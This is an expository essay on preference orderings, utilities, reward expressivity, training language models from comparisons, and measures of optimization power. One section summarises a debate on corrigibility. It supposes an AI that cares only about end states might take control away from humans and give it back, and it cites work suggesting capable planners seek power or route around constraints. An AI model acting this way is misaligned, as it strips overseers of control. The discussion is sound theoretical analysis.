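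A version of this rule is used to train language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a method that ranks one model above another if people are more likely to prefer its responses. This method can also produce cycles, even when each person's ranking is transitive, because a majority may prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

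The method deals with cycles by choosing a maximal lottery, which is a mixture that no alternative is more likely to beat than to lose to. For the three dice, the first die is rolled with probability 0.41 and each of the others with probability 0.29. This gives the agent something to choose, but it doesn't turn the cycle into a ranking of the dice.

### Does optimization need more than an ordering?

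Altair used his example to separate optimization from agency. In his view, optimization is just a state moving up an ordering, while an agent also has to pick actions whose results are uncertain, which requires a utility function. He gave gradient descent and natural selection as examples of optimization without utilities. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to lower a measure of error. He said it only finds the direction in which that number goes down. He allowed that someone might be able to describe these processes as calculating expected utility, but said he had never needed to.

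An agent can act without a utility function, and without deciding which of the two lotteries is better, by tossing a coin between the cautious and bold actions. It would then reach A, B, D and E with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.30. But the ordering doesn't rank the coin toss above either action, and for an agent that has utilities, the toss is never better than the better of the two actions.

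Other readers questioned where Altair drew the line between agents and other systems. One suggested that gradient descent is an agent under a published definition that counts systems "moved by reasons". Altair replied that he was using the word "agent" differently, and that applying it to gradient descent seemed far from its everyday meaning. Another thought that everything trivially has a utility function, so only some further condition on the function could separate agents from the rest.

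A third reader imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and suggested that these frequencies might serve as something like utilities. The reader saw that it would be circular to derive utilities from what the ball usually does and then use them to measure how well it optimizes. The frequencies also don't show which gambles the ball would accept, as utilities are supposed to. Altair replied that he had been working only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so the question of how often something happens doesn't arise.

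That restriction largely explains why an ordering was enough for him. If every action has one known result, the agent can pick an action whose result ranks highest. Gradient descent is a less clear case. Relabeling the error with other numbers in the same order doesn't change the direction that lowers it fastest, although it can change the size of the steps. But in practice the error is usually an average over many training examples, and a change that helps with some examples and hurts with others can raise or lower the average depending on the sizes of the effects. Once the average is fixed, the procedure needs only an ordering of the network's settings, but the average itself depends on cardinal information, meaning the sizes of the errors and not just their order.

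### Training a model from comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons. A person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model accordingly. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no algorithm that uses only these comparisons can always select the model that the developer most prefers.

The proof needs just two models and two prompts. The first model responds better to one prompt, the second model responds better to the other, and the models are otherwise identical. Two possible developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models. Both would give the same answers to every comparison. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both, however many comparisons of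 this kind it collects, and one developer gets the model they like less.

In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has better spelling and style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

A model is like a lottery in which the prompt is the chance event, and the proof of one supporting theorem relies on this similarity. Comparisons settle the choice between two models if one is better on every prompt. Otherwise they may not, and even a full ordering of all the responses across prompts might not be enough. Suppose two prompts are equally common and equally important, and one model produces A and E while the other produces B and D. Neither lottery dominates, so the choice still depends on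 how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between D and E.

Existing methods extract numbers from comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the more often people choose one response over another, the larger the difference in quality. If 60% of choices favor a response, its estimated advantage is 0.41, and if 90% do, it is 2.20. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost the same, but the second difference matters much more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the frequency is unknown. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that comparisons contain no errors, so it doesn't rule out learning the sizes of these differences from people's inconsistencies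 if the Bradley–Terry assumption were true. But the spelling example is a good reason to doubt that assumption, since it shows that similar frequencies can come from very different gaps in quality.

Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer's preferences. When many people's preferences count, Halpern and colleagues show that how often people prefer each response generally doesn't reveal which has the higher average utility, even when there are only two responses. For example, one comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Still, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and are nearly free of noise, a rule called maximal lotteries keeps the worst-case loss of average utility about as small as any rule using such comparisons can.

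### Asking people how much

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They prove that an algorithm with enough of this data will select the most preferred model, assuming the answers are accurate and each extra dollar always adds the same utility. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people, none of whom actually paid anything. The labelers said naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

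They ran three experiments comparing a standard training method, direct preference optimization, with a version that also used the amounts:

- In the first, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. The version with amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and the standard method did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when the labeler was indifferent.
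- In the second, an automatic scoring program took the place of the labelers. The version with amounts scored higher after 2,000 training steps than the standard method did after more than 14,000.
- In the third, they trained a chatbot on the human judgments. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When each case counted in proportion to the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The standard method did better on questions of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

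The first experiment is the most direct test, because people said which model they preferred. Comparisons alone were usually enough in that setting. The second experiment used exact scores, which human labelers can't provide. In the third, the new method improved the responses that people said mattered most and did worse on style, as one would expect if the amounts carried information about importance.

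Other researchers have tried to estimate the strength of preferences without asking for an amount. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it hard to report cardinal values and that saying whether a preference is strong or weak is often easier. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used strong/weak labels to train a model that scores responses. The labels improved the model's result on a standard test by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between annotators as a sign of strength improved it by 3 points. The time people took to answer was not a useful signal in that dataset, perhaps because they were also answering other questions.

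People don't necessarily have to report numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's calibration uses only comparisons between lotteries, and Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as another possible source of cardinal data. A labeler could also say whether she would rather have the medical correction or both improvements in style. That comparison would settle which of the two models in Whitfill and Slocum's illustration she prefers.

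## Does the ordering rank final states or whole histories?

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, but this definition leaves open how much of the past an outcome includes. A state is how things are at one moment. A history is the sequence of states from start to finish, along with the agent's actions if they matter. An ordering over states compares single moments, but each course of action passes through many states, so we need an ordering over histories to rank courses of action.

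The simplest kind of ordering over histories ranks them by their final states alone, which creates very large indifference classes. With five states and four steps, there are 5⁴ = 625 histories. If an agent with the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E cares only about where a history ends, 250 histories tie for best, 250 tie in the middle and 125 tie for worst. An ordering over complete histories could give each of the 625 its own rank.

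Suppose two homeowners, Anna and Ben, both prefer a new kitchen to their old one, and the old one to none. Renovating would take each of them from the old kitchen to no kitchen, and then to the new one. Anna ranks histories by their final state, so she renovates. Ben ranks them by the worst state they contain, so he keeps his old kitchen. Both rank the three states the same way, so an observer who knew only that ranking couldn't predict that they would act differently.

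### Comparing two runs

Anna's rule requires a final state. If a process lasts for a fixed number of steps, this is the state after the last step. Many processes have no natural end, so whoever compares two runs has to choose an end point.

Averaging over time would avoid that choice, but an ordering contains no numbers to average, and numbering the ranks is as arbitrary here as it was for lotteries. We can still pick out one state by its rank, such as the worst, the median or the best. These are quantiles of the states that the run passes through. Three four-step runs show how much depends on the choice:

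| Run | States | Worst | Median | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rise | B, A, A, D | {A} | {A} | {D, E} |
| Steady | B, C, C, B | {B, C} | {B, C} | {B, C} |
| Late fall | D, E, D, A | {A} | {D, E} | {A} |

The median here is the second-lowest of the four states. Ranking by final state puts the late rise first, ranking by worst state puts the steady run first, and ranking by median puts the late fall first. If the histories end one step earlier, the ranking by final state reverses, with the late fall at D, the steady run at C and the late rise at A.

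If we ranked histories by their average, the result would depend on how we numbered the ranks. With ranks numbered 1, 2 and 3, the late fall has the highest average, 2.5 against 2 for the steady run. With 1, 99 and 100, the steady run has the highest, 99 against about 75 for the late fall. No numbering that keeps the ranks in order puts the late rise first, because the late fall spends more steps than the late rise in {D, E} and more steps in {B, C} or above. This is stochastic dominance, which applies to shares of time just as it does to chances.

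The choice of quantile also changes what counts as good steering. A high quantile favors an agent that reaches a peak, even if it can't stay there, and a low one favors an agent that keeps things from getting bad. We could instead require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but that would rule out Anna's renovation. We could also wait until a run settles, but then we would need a test for when it has settled.

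In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) suggest a way to compare policies when time is endless. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the history so far. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the histories it has produced always rank at least as high, even if the order switched many times before then. Suppose two policies produce runs that alternate between A and D forever, with one at D whenever the other is at A. If we rank histories by their latest state, neither policy is at least as good as the other, so the ranking of policies is incomplete.

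### Do later states contain the past?

One reply to the horizon problem is that nobody needs to combine states across time, because a later state already contains whatever mattered about the earlier ones. If Ben hates living without a kitchen, the state after a renovation includes his bad memories and restaurant bills as well as the new kitchen. He can rank that state below one with the old kitchen and no bad memories.

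The reply holds if the agent is indifferent between any two histories that end in the same state. It fails if the model separates the agent from its environment and ranks only states of the environment, because those states leave out Ben's memories. It also fails if the agent cares about the past for its own sake. For example, a patient might prefer a painless operation to a painful one followed by a drug that erases every trace of the pain, even though her condition afterward is the same in both cases.

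The reply always works if we describe states in full physical detail. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one, so in a closed system two different histories never reach exactly the same state at the same time. We could therefore rewrite any ordering over histories as an ordering over final states. But the patient would then have to rank arrangements of air molecules by what they imply about her operation, and no observer could use such an ordering to predict anything.

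Adding a record to the state is more practical. Ben's rule needs only the worst kitchen so far, while the median rule needs a count of the steps spent at each rank. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines the general question of how little a model must add to the state for an agent to evaluate its preferences one step at a time.

### Caring about what happens on the way

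Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that the choice between states and histories bears on whether people could correct or switch off a very capable AI. He contrasted preferences over future states with any other kind of preference. He originally called the other kind "preferences over trajectories", but changed the wording because it confused readers.

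Byrnes uses "future states" to mean the world after a course of action is over, and especially long after. A preference about the world in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 qualifies, but a preference that humans remain in control doesn't, because it also concerns what happens while the AI is carrying out its plan. An AI that cared only about whether humans were in control at the end would be indifferent between leaving them in control throughout and taking control away and giving it back later, if both histories ended in the same state. It could then choose whichever took slightly less effort.

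Several readers disputed the distinction. One pointed out that a scene in which a pizza-shop employee runs around frantically while the customer laughs is also a future state. Another asked why a preference could cover many dates but not the dates during the plan, and thought that "humans remain in control" was a preference about every future moment. They are right that one ordering over histories can represent both kinds of preference, but this doesn't answer Byrnes's question of whether the agent ranks two plans equally when they lead to the same later world by different routes.

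Another commenter objected that preferences over histories are also preferences about consequences in the physical world, and cited a finding by the AI researcher Alex Turner that such preferences would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Ranking histories therefore makes an agent safer only if it ranks the right ones highly, and Byrnes conceded that he didn't know how to state a preference for human control mathematically.

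Participants also disagreed about what earlier researchers had assumed. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* noted that a paper on indifference defines reward on histories, a paper on corrigibility defines utility on a sequence of action, observation and action, and a third paper specifies a reward at every step. The commenter suggested that preferences over future states were a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes said he hadn't read the indifference paper, but replied that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, at least, seemed to expect powerful AIs to care only about the long term. Others thought he had misread Yudkowsky, and that such an AI's utility would cover the whole course of the universe.

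A highly capable agent can have preferences over final states or over whole histories. The friend driving to the airport can be an excellent driver and still refuse to run a red light on an empty road. A critic of Byrnes argued that a powerful planner will find a way around any constraint that isn't part of what it is optimizing. That is a reason to include the constraint in the ordering, which an ordering over histories allows. But this flexibility makes the model less useful to an observer, because any behavior fits some ordering over histories.

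### When can an agent act on an ordering over histories?

If the result of every action is certain and there are finitely many histories, any weak order over histories is enough to guide the agent. The agent picks one of the best complete histories still open to it and follows it. It never has a reason to switch, because that history remains possible while some of the alternatives do not.

Chance makes this harder because the agent must rank lotteries over histories, and its policy must cover every situation that chance might put it in. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) call a policy optimal if, in every situation that can arise, no other policy offers a better lottery from there on. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists.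 Their example is a ranking in which an action is bad while a chance event is undecided but good once the event has turned out a particular way.

An agent with Altair's ordering, A < B < C < D < E, can run into the same problem if it judges lotteries by their medians. In the earlier example, there was a 40% chance that the result would be A whatever the agent did, and otherwise it could choose between D for sure and a bold action that gives E with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Beforehand, the agent prefers the plan of taking D. Once it learns that it has a choice, it prefers the bold action, which has a median of E. Randomizing doesn't help, because a policy must choose the bold action with probability below about 0.42 to be optimal beforehand and above about 0.83 to be optimal afterward.

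The median rule lacks a property that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. A ranking is consistent if, whenever M is at least as good as L, mixing the same proportion of a third lottery into both leaves M's mixture at least as good as L's. They prove that if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has an optimal policy that never randomizes.

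The proof works backward from the last step, like backward induction in games. Suppose the agent has an optimal way to continue from every situation at the next step. Any action leads to a mixture of those situations, and by consistency, improving the continuation in each one can't make the mixture worse. So the agent only has to pick the action with the best mixture. The same argument then applies one step earlier.

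Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows a strict preference to become a tie. For example, an agent might rank safe lotteries by expected utility, rank every lottery with any chance of disaster below all the safe ones, and compare the risky lotteries only by their chance of disaster. It may strictly prefer one safe lottery to another, but adding the same 1% chance of disaster to both makes them tie. No reward function can express this ranking, even one that depends on the whole history, but the agent still has an optimal policy. The same is true of many agents that use a secondary aim only to break exact ties in their main one.

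An agent with a consistent ranking may not need to remember its whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that it can act optimally on a summary of the past exactly when, at each step and for each summary, at least one action is optimal after every possible history with that summary.

### What rewards for single steps cannot express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize the expected sum of numerical rewards. Designers usually use a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what came before. They often multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the expressions of a language, with preference orderings as their meaning. Two sets of rewards can then express the same ordering, and some orderings may have no rewards that express them.

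*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that such orderings exist, both for policies and for histories. In its counterexample, an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should choose different actions in the two states. A diner who chooses fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and wants variety, has the same preferences. His ordering has two indifference classes, with fish–meat and meat–fish in the top class and fish–fish and meat–meat in the bottom one.

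Let the rewards at lunch be a for fish and b for meat, and let the rewards at dinner be c for fish and d for meat.

1. After fish for lunch, meat must be the better dinner. So a + γd > a + γc, which requires d > c.
2. After meat for lunch, fish must be the better dinner. So b + γc > b + γd, which requires c > d.
3. Both can't be true, so no Markov reward expresses the ordering, whatever the value of γ.

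The two varied days can't even tie for best unless all four days tie, because a tie for best forces c = d and a = b. Including what he had for lunch in the state solves this. "Dinner after fish" and "dinner after meat" are then different states, and a reward of 1 for switching expresses his ordering exactly.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. For any finite environment, their algorithms find a suitable reward or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But an ordering that rewards can express in each of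 two environments may need a different reward in each.

Bowling and colleagues later worked out exactly which rankings of lotteries over finite histories a Markov reward can express if the discount may vary from step to step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history, since each step's reward can be the change in utility that step brings. A Markov reward requires one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which says that putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the utility gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. The diner violates this axiom because he ranks the two dinners in opposite orders after fish and after meat, and no factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a ranking.

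An agent that dislikes variation can violate it too. Suppose it receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the number it didn't get, so the total is always 1. As with the diner, recording the earlier result in the state solves the problem.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, dropped continuity and kept the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They added memorylessness, which requires that putting a non-terminal event before two lotteries over histories preserves their ranking. A terminal event instead makes everything after it tie. Under these axioms, each event has a list of rewards, and the agent compares the expected totals lexicographically. In their example, safety comes before ordinary reward, so the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path but chooses the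 high reward when both paths are equally safe.

Lists can help the diner, whose preferences violate memorylessness, but only if they aren't compared lexicographically. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that for any set of policies that don't randomize, some multidimensional Markov reward can characterize that set. One total can count the diner's fish meals and another his meat meals. He wants the days on which both totals equal 1.

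## Can steering be measured from the ordering alone?

An agent that finishes in the top class of its ordering may have steered there, or it may have ended up there without steering. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a score based on how unlikely such a good result would have been without steering. The score requires the agent's ordering and a baseline distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if the agent were not steering. It doesn't require utilities.

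The optimization power of an outcome X is

OP(X) = −log₂ P(upper set of X),

where P is the baseline probability. In words, it is the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline chance of doing at least as well as X. The unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves that chance. Without steering, a result worth 10 bits or more would come up once in 1,024 tries on average.

If the five outcomes in the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E are equally likely at baseline, the scores are:

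| Outcome reached | Baseline chance of doing at least as well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| D or E | 2/5 | 1.32 bits |
| B or C | 4/5 | 0.32 bits |
| A | 1 | 0 bits |

Ties limit how much steering can be measured. Suppose the agent stops caring about the difference between the top two classes, so that B, C, D and E all tie. The highest score it can get with full control then falls from 1.32 bits to 0.32, even though its abilities haven't changed. With no ties at all, its best outcome would score 2.32 bits.

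Ties also prevent the scores for separate tasks from adding up. If someone wants a fair coin to land heads and it does, the result scores 1 bit. If she tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because all three sequences with exactly two heads tie, and half of the eight possible sequences have at least two.

### From outcomes to actions

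A single good result may be luck. A gambler who bets on one of the 37 numbers on a roulette wheel and wins gets a result that scores 5.2 bits, although he had no influence on the wheel. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimization power of an action as the probability-weighted average of the bits scored by the outcomes it may lead to. By this definition, the gambler's bet scores 0.14 bits whether he wins or loses.

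In the earlier comparison, the weaker agent reached {A}, {B, C} and {D, E} with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the stronger one with probabilities 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. If the five outcomes have equal baseline probabilities, the weaker agent averages 0.56 bits and the stronger one 1.01.

The baseline averages 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.66 bits, so an average above zero isn't evidence of steering. If we subtract the baseline average, the stronger agent scores 0.35 bits and the weaker agent scores −0.10, which is worse than no steering.

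### Choosing a baseline

Yudkowsky's simplest version counts outcomes, which amounts to treating them all as equally likely. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of an ordering that ranks the continued operation of the laws of physics above a huge number of ways of breaking them. By simple counting, anything with this ordering is an extremely powerful optimizer. A realistic baseline gives the top outcome a probability of about 1, so reaching it scores about 0 bits.

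The length of the list matters even when every outcome on it is possible. Suppose an agent prefers smaller numbers and prints 0. This is equally easy whether the printer has room for ten digits or twenty, but counting gives the result 33 bits in the first case and 66 in the second.

Another reader imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best world in the agent's ordering, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, but the size of the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random, pressing the better one scores 1 bit. The score is enormous only if the baseline ranges over worlds where nobody is standing in front of the buttons.

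The reader considered the reply that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and that a suitable baseline would reflect this. But the reader thought working out how likely each outcome is by default was the entire problem, because it requires knowing what makes some outcomes harder to achieve than others.

In the usual baseline for the friend driving to the airport, he turns at random at each intersection. To construct it, the observer removes his wish to reach the airport from her model of the world but keeps the roads, the car and his ability to turn the wheel. She must therefore decide what counts as part of the agent before she can measure its steering, which limits the measure's use for finding agents.

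Complete outcomes raise a related problem because they include the agent. If the baseline describes a world without a tidying robot, it gives zero probability to "tidy room with robot". Ties solve this when the robot's ordering ranks a tidy room equally with or without the robot, because the upper set of "tidy room with robot" then includes "tidy room without robot", which has a positive baseline probability. If the ordering ranks the tidy room with the robot even slightly higher, the upper set has probability zero and the score is infinite.

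### Does the score depend on what the observer knows?

In the same discussion, Garrett Baker objected that the more someone knows about how an agent works, the less optimized its results would look. Under this measure, a programmer who knows where her algorithm will end up would have to say that it isn't optimizing. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis that an atom is present predicts the world, and he didn't think a theory of atoms could be based on that definition.

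One participant replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed nothing was optimizing. The programmer doesn't believe this, but she can still calculate how surprised such a person would be. The participant added that the score measures how much optimization has happened without defining optimization, just as length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

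Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. The score doesn't depend on her uncertainty about the robot, but it rises if she becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy.

Baker's side answered that the world goes only one way, so someone who knew everything would have no alternatives to compare it with. The participant who had described the robot suggested a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens each time. This answers much of the objection, because anyone can repeat the experiment and get the same frequencies, whatever they believe. But it doesn't determine what should replace the robot, and the result depends on that choice. The result may be 11 bits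 if nothing replaces the robot, but it is 1 bit if a cleaner comes every other day instead.

People choose baselines informally too. Yudkowsky noted that obvious solutions don't impress people, even ones that would be very hard for a chimpanzee, because people compare them with what a human could find without effort.

### Skill, resources and effort

Wealth and power raise the score just as skill does, so a foolish king will often score higher than a brilliant peasant. When a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He described it as *efficient* optimization across many domains, so the number of bits is only part of it. To compare skill, an observer can give two agents the same resources and the same task.

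*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress toward its goal. By that standard, a king who spends a fortune on a small improvement could score below a peasant who gets the same improvement for a day's work. The paper acknowledges that value exists only relative to a goal, and compares this to information, which exists only relative to a prior.

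Bits also don't measure effort. Suppose one person wants ten heavy rocks on the bottom shelf of a cabinet and another wants them on the top shelf. If the shelves are the same size and the baseline weights all arrangements equally, both results score the same, although the top shelf requires much more lifting. A commenter made a similar point about search: climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest of many, even if both summits are equally unlikely to be found at random. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which depends on the method of search, so a problem that stumps one mind may be trivial for another.

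Someone who wants to measure effort must also decide whose effort to count. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers built the chess computer Deep Blue once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game. If each win counts as 3 bits and the ordering ranks winning every game above all other outcomes, a hundred straight wins count as 300 bits, even though the machine is no better at chess than it was after the first.

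### A tail probability is not a likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process. A commenter objected that the score uses the wrong probability for this purpose. It uses the baseline chance of doing *at least* as well, which statisticians call a tail probability. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with an optimizer, compared with how likely it is without one.

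In the commenter's example, we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is therefore evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though the baseline would do at least as well only once in 1,024 tries.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with the stronger agent. It reaches {B, C} with probability 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the baseline. An observer who sees B or C should therefore become less confident that this agent was at work, even though the result scores 0.32 bits. The agent reaches {D, E} with probability 0.70, compared with 0.40 for the baseline, so a result there favors the agent by a ratio of 1.75. The ratio would equal 2.5, the reciprocal of the tail probability of 0.4, only if the agent always reached {D, E}.

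The commenter conceded that the score might still work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Without such an assumption, the observer must also predict what the agent would do.

### Bits are not utilities

The scores rise with rank and are equal for ties, so they form a utility function that fits the ordering. It is tempting to use them for choices between lotteries, but the result then depends on the baseline:

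| Baseline chances of {A}, {B, C} and {D, E} | B for sure | Even chance of A or D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.32 bits | 0.66 bits |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.00 bits | 0.66 bits |

An agent that maximized its average score would take the gamble with the first baseline and B with the second, even though its ordering is the same in both rows. On a scale where A is 0 and D is 1, B has a utility of about 0.24 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The baseline describes what would happen without the agent's steering, so we can't infer from it what risks the agent is willing to take.

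With a suitable baseline, the scores can match any utility function that fits the ordering, as long as there are finitely many classes and the worst has utility 0. We set the baseline chance of finishing in a given class or a better one to 2⁻ᵘ, where u is that class's utility. For example, if three classes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, these chances are 1, ½ and ¼, so the classes themselves have baseline chances of ½, ¼ and ¼. The scores are then 0, 1 and 2 bits. Treating bits as utilities therefore doesn't narrow down the utility function any further than the ordering does.

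Giving every outcome the same baseline chance isn't neutral either. With five outcomes and no ties, the steps from the worst outcome to the best are 0.32, 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit. Because the steps grow toward the top, the measure favors gambles. In Altair's example, the bold action averages 1.39 bits and the cautious one 1.02.

### Adding utilities to the measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that reflected how much better one outcome is than another. They thought reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, so the measure shouldn't depend on either.

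Simple proposals fail this test. Suppose we divide the gain in expected utility by the starting expected utility. An action that raises expected utility from 1 to 2 scores 1. If we add 9 to every utility, the same action raises it from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1. Altair ran into this problem when he tried to base a measure on the rate of change of expected utility.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They replaced the baseline probability of X's upper set with the share of baseline expected utility above the minimum that comes from that set. The score is the negative logarithm of this share. With equal baseline chances and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three classes, the five outcomes contribute 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. D and E together contribute 4 of the 6, so D scores 0.58 bits.

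This score doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, but it does depend on what the worst outcome is. Suppose we add an outcome with a utility of −100 that can never happen. The contributions become 100, 101, 101, 102 and 102, and D's score rises to 1.31 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims the opposite, that a terrible enough outcome makes the score arbitrarily low. But by the definition, such an outcome makes the differences between the other utilities negligible, even if it can never happen, so the utilities lose their influence and the scores approach Yudkowsky's.

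The proposal also fails in the case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to expected utility, so the upper set of the second best of three outcomes always contains all of it. The second-best outcome therefore scores 0 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

### Wentworth's link to description length

John Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), found a different connection between utilities and bits. An efficient code uses short strings for likely messages and long ones for unlikely messages. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "j". In the best code for a given set of probabilities, a message with probability q takes −log₂ q bits.

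Wentworth turns a utility function into such probabilities. In base 2, each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its utility. Better outcomes therefore have shorter descriptions, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length. For example, building a house from piles of lumber shortens the description of the world in a code that treats houses as likely.

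With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three classes of the running example, the descriptions of A, B and D take 3.70, 2.70 and 1.70 bits. Going from A to D saves 2 bits, the same as the gain in utility. If we multiply the utilities by 10, the preferences stay the same but the saving becomes 20 bits. Wentworth points out that many codes fit each utility function, one for each choice of scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the equivalence holds but isn't a useful measure of optimization power, because its bits are just units of utility.

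The essay also uses the equivalence to interpret what the agent is doing. The average description length is the sum of how unpredictable the world is and how far its probabilities are from those in the code. If the world's unpredictability is fixed, maximizing expected utility means making the world resemble a particular model as closely as possible. This interpretation doesn't determine how much the agent has steered.

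### An impossibility result

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a utility-based measure should do. The measure takes a baseline lottery, the lottery that the agent's action produces, and a utility function over finitely many outcomes. They asked for six formal properties:

1. Small changes in the lotteries or the utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
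3. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero when the action leaves expected utility at its baseline value.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

They also asked, informally, that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should lead to insights that expected utility doesn't already provide, just as Shannon's measure of information led to insights that probability alone didn't.

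Any measure with the six formal properties is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. The proof has three steps.

- The rule for mixtures means that an action's score is the average of some number v(X) attached to each outcome X.
- Higher expected utility has to mean a higher score, so v ranks all lotteries exactly as u does. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, v = au + b for some positive a.
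- The score is zero when expected utility doesn't change, so b must make the baseline average of v zero.

The score is therefore a × (expected utility with the action − expected utility at baseline). The factor a can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. One version divides the gain by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the stronger agent scores (1.65 − 1.20)/2, or about 0.23, and the weaker one scores −0.05.

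The impossibility is partly a matter of judgment, since "interesting" has no formal definition. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel said that a cleverly chosen factor might still prove useful.

A stricter impossibility follows if the conditions also cover an agent that ranks all outcomes equally. No action changes that agent's expected utility, so its score is always zero. If we multiply any other agent's utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers, its score can't change, but its utilities approach total indifference, so by continuity its score must approach zero. The score must therefore be zero for every agent, which contradicts the requirement that better actions score higher. The conditions are consistent only if we exclude total indifference.

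Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, meets the conditions on scale, zero point and mixtures, but not the other three. It jumps when a tie forms. As the utility of B and C rises toward that of D and E, D's score stays at 1.32 bits, then drops to 0.32 when the utilities become equal. The measure can also give a higher score to a gamble with lower expected utility, and the baseline's average score isn't zero. These are faults only if the measure is supposed to follow expected utility.

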